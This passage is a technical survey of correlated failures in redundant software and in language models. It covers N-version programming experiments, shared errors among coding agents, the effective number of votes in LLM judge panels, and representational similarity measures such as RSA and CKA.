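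### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, used radar data to evaluate 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

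Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20's conditional miss rate as a checker of version 8 was therefore 100%, even though it was right on 99.9% of all inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia program failed on any of those.

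Some joint failures happened because students made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But shared mistakes did not always cause many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. Each of their programs failed at least 71 times because of this, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

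Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that versions also failed on the same inputs because of apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs. A count of shared faults would miss these joint failures, so they have to be counted directly.

In the reply, Knight and Leveson respond to Avizienis and several of his former students, who had argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They say the critics had not tested for independence in their own experiments. They cite a NASA study that also rejected independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favored.

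### Why programmers who never meet make the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how programs can fail together even if nothing connects the people who wrote them. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the same specification. The function θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x, so a high θ means a hard input. If we draw two programs separately, their failures on a given input are independent:

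P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The overall joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² across inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so when difficulty varies, two programs drawn at random will fail together more often than independence predicts.

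Suppose that a tenth of inputs make a program fail half the time, and the rest make it fail 1% of the time.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 | 5.9% |
| Joint failure rate if independent | 0.059² | 0.35% |
| Actual joint failure rate | 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² | 2.5% |

The two programs fail together about seven times as often as independence predicts. When one program fails, the input is a hard one 85% of the time, so the other program also fails 43% of the time. Even if the programs were more reliable, with every failure rate in the example ten times lower, they would still fail together about seven times as often as independence predicts.

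This effect is also why analysts must decide whether to adjust for difficulty in benchmark data. Here, though, difficulty is defined over a whole population of possible programs, not just the ones an analyst happened to compare.

The formula describes the average over many randomly drawn pairs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, as version 24 and the Virginia programs did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that θ is practically impossible to estimate for a new project, because doing so would require many separately written programs. The theory gives engineers good reason not to assume independence, but they still have to test the pair they intend to use.

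### Different methods can have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Inputs that are hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

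joint failure rate = average of θ(A) × average of θ(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If each method has trouble with a different tenth of the inputs, and the failure rates are otherwise the same as in the example, the joint failure rate falls to 0.11%, below the 0.35% expected under independence. If half of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, the joint rate is 1.3%, well above 0.35% but only about half the rate for two programs written with the same method.

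Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and the negative example they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment. They still expect using different methods to help if the methods are equally reliable. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs written with A may work better together than one written with each, even though the two A programs have more similar weaknesses. Checker C, which was less accurate but less correlated, involved the same trade-off.

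### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in 23 combinations of agent and model. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

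On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. This comparison understates the dependence, because one program failed 10,469 times and is responsible for most of the expected coincidences. The results for each language are more striking:

| | Programs | Expected joint failures | Actual joint failures |
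|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

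Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports a narrower claim. They describe the circle error as an implementation mistake and call the specification ambiguous only for two other conditions, which concern angles. The circle part of the task seems to have been hard rather than unclear, so rewording an ambiguous passage would not have prevented most of the joint failures. Knight and Leveson likewise attributed none of their students' common faults to the specification.

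Using different tools made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same system. The figure was also 55% for pairs written in different languages. But the experiment covers only one specification, and a single hard piece of geometry produced most of this overlap.

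### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks with far fewer tests for each. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompting styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed basic tests.

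For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculate Z, the number of standard deviations by which joint failures exceed what independence predicts. Z equals the error correlation phi multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average Z of 2.04 corresponds to a phi of about 0.68. On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. These figures exclude programs that passed every test.

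On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average Z rose to 3.39. Most of the increase comes from the number of tests. There were about twice as many edge-case tests, which would raise Z to about 3.0 even if phi stayed the same. Nogueira and colleagues instead take the increase to mean that failures coincide more on difficult inputs.

The choice of model mattered more than the language, and the prompting style hardly mattered. The average Z was 0.80 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash but 2.40 between two of the weaker models. Stronger models generally shared fewer failures with the others. They were often compared with much weaker models, whose simple errors they avoided. Goel and colleagues found that errors become more similar as models improve, but they compared models of similar accuracy, so the two results may not conflict.

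The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. Its 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. On another problem, many programs used an algorithm that was too slow, so they failed on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

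Two programs with a low error correlation in tests may still share a flaw. If they do, they may fail together more often on inputs unlike those in the tests.

### Voting can help without independence

In Knight and Leveson's data, N-version programming reduced failures on average. The average failure rate was 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for majority votes of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have reduced failures by a factor of roughly 600, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting. These results are often cited as a reason not to use N-version programming, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude that it fails.

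A majority vote of three programs is more likely to be right than a single program on inputs where fewer than half of the possible programs fail. Voting makes no difference where exactly half fail, and it makes a wrong answer more likely where more than half fail. In the earlier example, where a tenth of inputs each cause half the programs to fail, voting among three lowers the failure rate only from 5.9% to 5.0%, compared with 1.0% if the programs failed independently. In this example, adding more programs could never bring the rate below 5%.

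Eckhardt and Lee also work through a case in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

The coding agents' programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, while majority votes among three programs averaged 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting helped much less on the 419 inputs with shared failures, where about 38% of programs and 31% of the possible groups of three failed. Still, 68% of the groups never failed on any input, compared with 56% of the individual programs.

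Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They counted a program, or a vote, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. Votes of three achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was 44% when the programs came from different models and 27% when they all came from one model.

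These averages compare a vote with a typical program, but a user may be able to choose one that is better than typical. The most reliable combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-program groups in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Voting is most useful when nobody knows in advance which program is best.

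A checker can be useful without outvoting the program it checks if there is a safe way to handle disagreement, as on the A310. In the example with a 5.9% failure rate, suppose a person investigates every input on which the two programs disagree. The person would have to investigate about 7% of inputs. At most 2.5% of inputs would produce an undetected error, and fewer if the programs sometimes fail with different outputs. The second program therefore more than halves the rate of undetected errors, even though the two programs' failures are far from independent.

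## Panels of models: how many independent votes they hold

Developers also use panels of several models that vote on an answer or a verdict. The classic argument for voting is a theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it covers majority votes between two options. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, each has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the votes are independent given which option is right. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with twenty-five. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

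Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. How much a larger panel helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

### The effective number of votes

In a large panel of models with independent errors, the share of models that are wrong on each item stays close to the average error rate. When the models err together, that share ranges from almost none on some items to almost all on others. The panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose share of errors would vary as much as the panel's does.

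To derive it, suppose that each of k models has an error indicator with variance v, and that every pair has the same error correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the share = (k × v + k × (k − 1) × r × v) / k² = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For m independent voters, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

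effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Models A and B, with an error correlation of 0.38, hold 1.45 votes between them. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no panel with that average correlation can hold more votes than that. With r at 0.39, the ceiling is about 2.6:

| Models in the panel | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

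A tenth model would add only 0.03 votes.

The formula doesn't include error rates, so it cannot predict how often the majority is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives an example from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok judges held 1.41 effective votes, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges held 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate.

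Predicting accuracy requires further assumptions. Li and Hai assume that each judge's verdict depends on a hidden score, part of which all judges share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit for the error rate of an unlimited majority:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one judge, assumed to be above one half, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' hidden scores. Φ is the normal distribution function used in item response theory. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between open-weight families. At that correlation, if each judge is 80% accurate, adding judges can lower the error rate from 20% to about 14% at best.

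### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these quantities for a panel that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31).

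Kohli also simulated a panel with independent errors. The simulation divided items into three levels of human disagreement, estimated how often each judge confused each pair of labels at each level, and then drew the nine votes separately.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
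| AlphaNLI (choose the better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of what independent voting would achieve. On MNLI, allowing for human disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall when disagreement was grouped into three levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. But human disagreement is a rough guide to what models find hard, so difficulty may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

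The comparison with the best judge makes voting look worse than it is, because Kohli picked that judge using the same labeled items that the judges were scored on. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so someone picking a judge blindly would have gained 4.5 points on average by using the vote instead. But on SNLI, the best judge's lead of 6.5 points is too large to be luck.

Using judges from more families did not remove the correlation between them. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

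Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would hold 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people in two ways. Kohli simulates the panels by drawing ten labels from the pool for each item, which removes any lasting habits that individual annotators share. The people also set the answer key, so a majority of them can be wrong only where no label had majority support, while any number of models can be wrong at once.

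### Attempts to repair the vote

Kohli tried three ways of weighting the judges. The first, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Gorbett and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually assume that errors are independent given the right answer, so they fail when models share errors. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weights based on error correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Dependence weights also added little to Kuai and colleagues' three-judge panel.

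Kohli's conclusion that correlated votes cause the shortfall and that no weighting can overcome them is stronger than the table supports. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed almost half of the shortfall. The second method gives nearly equal weights to judges with similar accuracies, so it could hardly have changed the result. A user with enough labeled items to identify a clearly better judge should consider using that judge alone.

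### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas the simulation with independent errors predicts fewer than one. Many of these items have no clear answer. Thirty-six of them came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half of the people chose the official answer. On average, 35% of people gave the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of the measured correlation therefore comes from models giving the same answer as a large minority of people.

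Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel held only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguous items don't fully explain the low count. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds shared failures even on simple tasks, which it tested with groups of four similar prompts. In groups where at least three of 18 models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of failures on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning group, whose answers people had checked, 15 models failed the same prompt.

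Wrong labels inflate the measured error correlation between judges more when the judges are accurate. Suppose two judges with independent errors answer yes-or-no questions, and 2% of the labels are wrong. If each judge is really right 95% of the time, their measured error correlation will be about 0.25, because both are usually marked wrong when the label is wrong. If each is right only 63% of the time, it will be below 0.01. Wrong labels could explain part of the high correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench, though probably not all of it.

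When models unanimously disagree with a question's label, that can help find mislabeled questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined the answers of three vision-language models on the MMStar benchmark. On 8.9% of the questions, every readable answer was the same option and differed from the official one. Annotators had found labeling errors at a rate of the same order. But the models also tended to choose the same wrong option, so a person has to check each case.

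### Pairs of models do not determine the all-wrong rate

The effective number of votes uses only correlations between pairs of models. Users of a larger panel may also need the all-wrong rate, which is the share of items that every model gets wrong. Chen proves with a three-model example that pairwise correlations do not determine this rate.

Suppose models X and Y are each wrong on half of all items, independently of each other, so the four combinations in the table are equally common. In the first panel, Z is wrong on the items where exactly one of X and Y is wrong, and right on the rest. In the second, Z is wrong on the items where both or neither of them are wrong.

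| X | Y | Z in the first panel | Z in the second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Z is also wrong half the time, and its errors are independent of X's and of Y's in both panels. The two panels therefore have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, and each holds three effective votes. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of items in the second panel and never in the first.

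The first panel does worse by majority vote. Two of its three models are wrong in three of the four cases, so its majority is right only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the second panel. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one model is usually right, but the majority may still be wrong.

### The ceiling on votes and routers

A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models. Neither a router nor a vote can return a right answer if none of the models has given one. Chen therefore uses the all-wrong rate to set a ceiling:

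accuracy of any selection method ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

Choosing among a panel's answers can reduce the best single model's error rate by at most that rate minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit does not apply to a system that reads the panel's answers and then writes a new one.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model was right on 83.6%, so picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one could have added 11.2 points.

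Chen used a hidden-score model like Li and Hai's to test whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this rate. The model predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs, and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The gap appeared to be 32-fold in an earlier version of the analysis, which used phi where the model requires the correlation between hidden scores.

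The prediction is exact for two models, but its error increases as the pool grows. Chen attributes this to a small share of questions that every model gets wrong. That share remains however many models are added, whereas the hidden-score model predicts that the all-wrong rate will fall toward zero. Faults in the answer key or the grading would produce the same pattern. With only 17 all-wrong problems, a few such faults would change the result considerably.

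Programming problems provide a check because Chen kept only those whose accepted solution passed the grader. Eighteen models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9% (interval 2.6% to 17.6%). This was 3.1 times the rate predicted from a single average correlation, but only 1.7 times the rate predicted from all the pairs. Five shared failures are too few to establish that the 1.7-fold difference is real.

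On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, perfect selection among 15 models would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model, but none of the four routers Chen tested clearly beat that model. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model. Majority votes among three models were on average 2 points less accurate than the best of the three on this mix, and 10 points less accurate on the harder MMLU-Pro. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

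### Removing the answer options

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Among the models and questions common to both tests, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

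The all-wrong rate depends on how many graders must accept an answer for it to count as right. It is 24.1% if all of them must and 3.8% if one is enough.

Chen concludes that the answer format, not the subject, determines whether models all fail together. Guessing is a likely reason. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right more than 99% of the time. So the ceiling on a multiple-choice test can be close to 100% partly because of lucky guesses, which voting cannot identify.

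Pool size also matters, because adding a model can lower the all-wrong rate but never raise it, and the test with options used almost three times as many models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed 6 of 46 questions from the same benchmark with the options in place. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong 5.1% of the time, with only three labels to choose from. Fixed options make joint failure less likely but do not rule it out in a panel of ordinary size.

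### When unanimity is still evidence

For a yes-or-no question and independent voters who are each right with probability p, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

where d is the winning margin. With p at 70%, nine unanimous voters would be right 99.95% of the time. Two voters who agree would be right 84% of the time, as would a majority of 8 to 6.

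Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, when the expected rate would be about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a narrower majority when judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

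*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examines agreement among repeated answers from one model. Fifty-three people in a university course asked GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. In all twelve comparisons, the most common answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

Agreement among a model's answers was a better sign of correctness when it was less common. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, only slightly more than the 48% for all cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, when asked to reason step by step, reached that level of agreement in 59% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 72% of those, compared with 58% overall.

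For these models, agreement was also a better sign of correctness on a mathematics contest with answers from 0 to 999 than on four-option questions. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) suggests that this is because scattered wrong answers cannot produce a large majority. High agreement is therefore misleading only when most votes go to the same wrong answer. However, this happens often. When the most common answer was wrong, it typically received two thirds to three quarters of all the wrong votes.

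Changing the question can expose some false agreement. When the options on 48 GPQA questions were reordered, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them, so part of its earlier agreement depended on the answer's position. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, challenged unanimous answers with evidence for the alternatives. A small Qwen model had given the same answer all eight times on 746 medical exam questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Across their tests, the challenge overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. An answer that changes under such a challenge is worth checking, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

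## Similarity of internal representations

Comparing outputs reveals little when two strong models make almost no errors on a test, or when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers who have the models' weights can still compare activations, because this only requires running the same inputs through both models. It is harder to tell what that comparison reveals about shared errors.

### Why activations do not line up

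Recording one layer's activations for a set of inputs gives a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so researchers usually keep the last token's list or average the lists.

The columns of two such tables do not correspond, because training starts from random weights and nothing determines in advance what each neuron will represent. An engineer could swap two neurons, together with their connections, without changing any output. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

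Suppose four networks, each with two neurons in the layer we compare, process the same four inputs:

| Input | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

If we plot the inputs as points, P places them at the corners of a square. Q's square is twice as large and turned by 90 degrees. P's first neuron responds only to inputs 1 and 2, and Q's only to inputs 3 and 4. There is therefore no correlation when we compare them neuron by neuron, even though the arrangement is the same. R stretches P's square tenfold in one direction. T matches R, except that inputs 3 and 4 land on the same point.

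### Comparing the arrangement of inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids matching neurons. It measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates one network's distances with the other's, often by rank:

RSA = rank correlation (distances in network 1, distances in network 2)

In P, the diagonals of the square measure 2 and the sides 1.41. Q doubles every distance, which keeps their order, so P and Q have an RSA of 1. In R, inputs 1 and 2 are 20 apart, but inputs 3 and 4 are still 2 apart, which is now the shortest distance. P and R have an RSA of 0.

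Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common score for neural networks. It starts by subtracting each neuron's average. For every pair of inputs i and j, it then multiplies their activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products to get S(i, j). The score compares these values across the two networks:

CKA = Σ S₁(i, j) × S₂(i, j) / √( Σ S₁(i, j)² × Σ S₂(i, j)² )

The sums run over all pairs, including each input with itself. For P, S is 1 for each input with itself, −1 between inputs 1 and 2 and between inputs 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise, so the squares add up to 8. Every value of S is four times as large for Q, so the CKA between P and Q is 32 / √(8 × 128) = 1. The CKA between P and R is 404 / √(8 × 40,004), or 0.71.

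| Pair | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| P and R | 0 | 0.71 |
| R and T | 1 | 0.99995 |

CKA does not change when the neurons are reordered, or when the whole arrangement is rotated, reflected, shifted, or scaled equally in all directions. The same is true of RSA with ordinary distances and ranks, as used here. If RSA instead measures distance by the correlation between two inputs' activations, a rotation can change the score. Stretching some directions more than others changes both CKA and RSA, although the network's next layer could undo the stretch. An older family of scores, based on canonical correlation analysis, is unaffected by uneven stretching as well as by the other changes. But Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that such a score can rate almost any two representations as identical when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

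These scores are unsuitable for comparing outputs, whose columns have fixed meanings. Two binary classifiers that always choose opposite classes would get a perfect CKA score, because swapping the columns of one output matrix gives the other.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. An engineer takes the first layers of network F and the later layers of network G, and trains a simple layer between them:

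input → first layers of F → stitching layer → later layers of G → answer

F and G stay fixed. If the combined network is about as accurate as G, F's activations contain the information that G's later layers use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment that joined a network trained to recognize objects with one trained to recognize places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

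Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a layer's input and output as an example. The layer converts its input into its output, but no stitching layer can recover information that the original layer discarded. They therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the original's in each direction and report the lower ratio. A ratio of 1 shows only that accuracy is equal, and the stitched network may still make errors on different items than the original.

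### How the scores mislead

R and T have almost perfect scores, but T cannot distinguish inputs 3 and 4. If those inputs have different right answers, no later layer in T can get both right, although R still could. Inputs 1 and 2 lie so far from the center that they contribute nearly all of the sum in CKA. A single outlier can also dominate the sum, because doubling its distance from the average in both networks multiplies its own term by 16. A few dominant directions or unusual inputs can therefore hide a difference that determines which answer a network gives.

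Layer width also affects the CKA score expected by chance. For unrelated random activations with no dominant direction, CKA is roughly d / (n + d) rather than 0, where d is the number of neurons in each layer and n is the number of inputs. With 2,000 neurons and 200 inputs, that is 0.91. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also criticizes the common practice of comparing every pair of layers and reporting the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

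To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs, so that its activations for one input line up with the other network's activations for a different one. They find the threshold that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed and calculate

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with 0 as the minimum. The formula resembles Cohen's kappa, with a threshold from shuffled data in place of expected agreement. When researchers report the best pair of layers, the correction repeats the search for the best pair in every shuffle.

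### Are capable models converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They suggested that this may happen because fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions.

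Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity as the share of an input's nearest neighbors that two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks shared more neighbors with one another. Language models that predicted text better also arranged picture captions more as vision models arranged the pictures. The highest overlap between language and vision models was 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten neighbors among 1,024 pictures, so the similarity was real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

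The hypothesis doesn't predict more shared errors. Models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would have fewer errors to share, and Huh and colleagues suggested that larger models might make fewer false statements. Models could still learn the same mistakes from similar data, but that would be a different kind of convergence from the one the hypothesis describes.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 204 pairs. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores did not rise systematically with model size. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in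 *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original hypothesis claims a much stricter kind of agreement than neighbor overlap can establish.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how much models agree on the distances between sentences, both near and far. They ran 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections through 16 language models and compared the second-to-last layers using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20% in at least one model, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. The models broadly agreed on which sentences were far apart, but much less on finer differences between nearby sentences.

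This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' result, because neighbor overlap can rise with capability and still be low. Part of the drop comes from the method, since keeping only pairs that are close in at least one model narrows the range of distances and tends to lower the correlation. A smoother weighting of nearby pairs gave the same pattern, so this selection rule probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

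Wu and Khosla then gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version, to see which features the agreement depends on. The first two rows use the same original sentences, and the third uses a different set.

| Change to one model's input | RSA before | RSA after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation changed ("Nobody is riding" to "A person is riding") | 0.43 | 0.18 |

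Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the score. The models may well represent the difference, but it contributes too little to the distances RSA compares to show up in the score. A high score on such sentences is therefore poor evidence that two models would both notice or both miss a role reversal.

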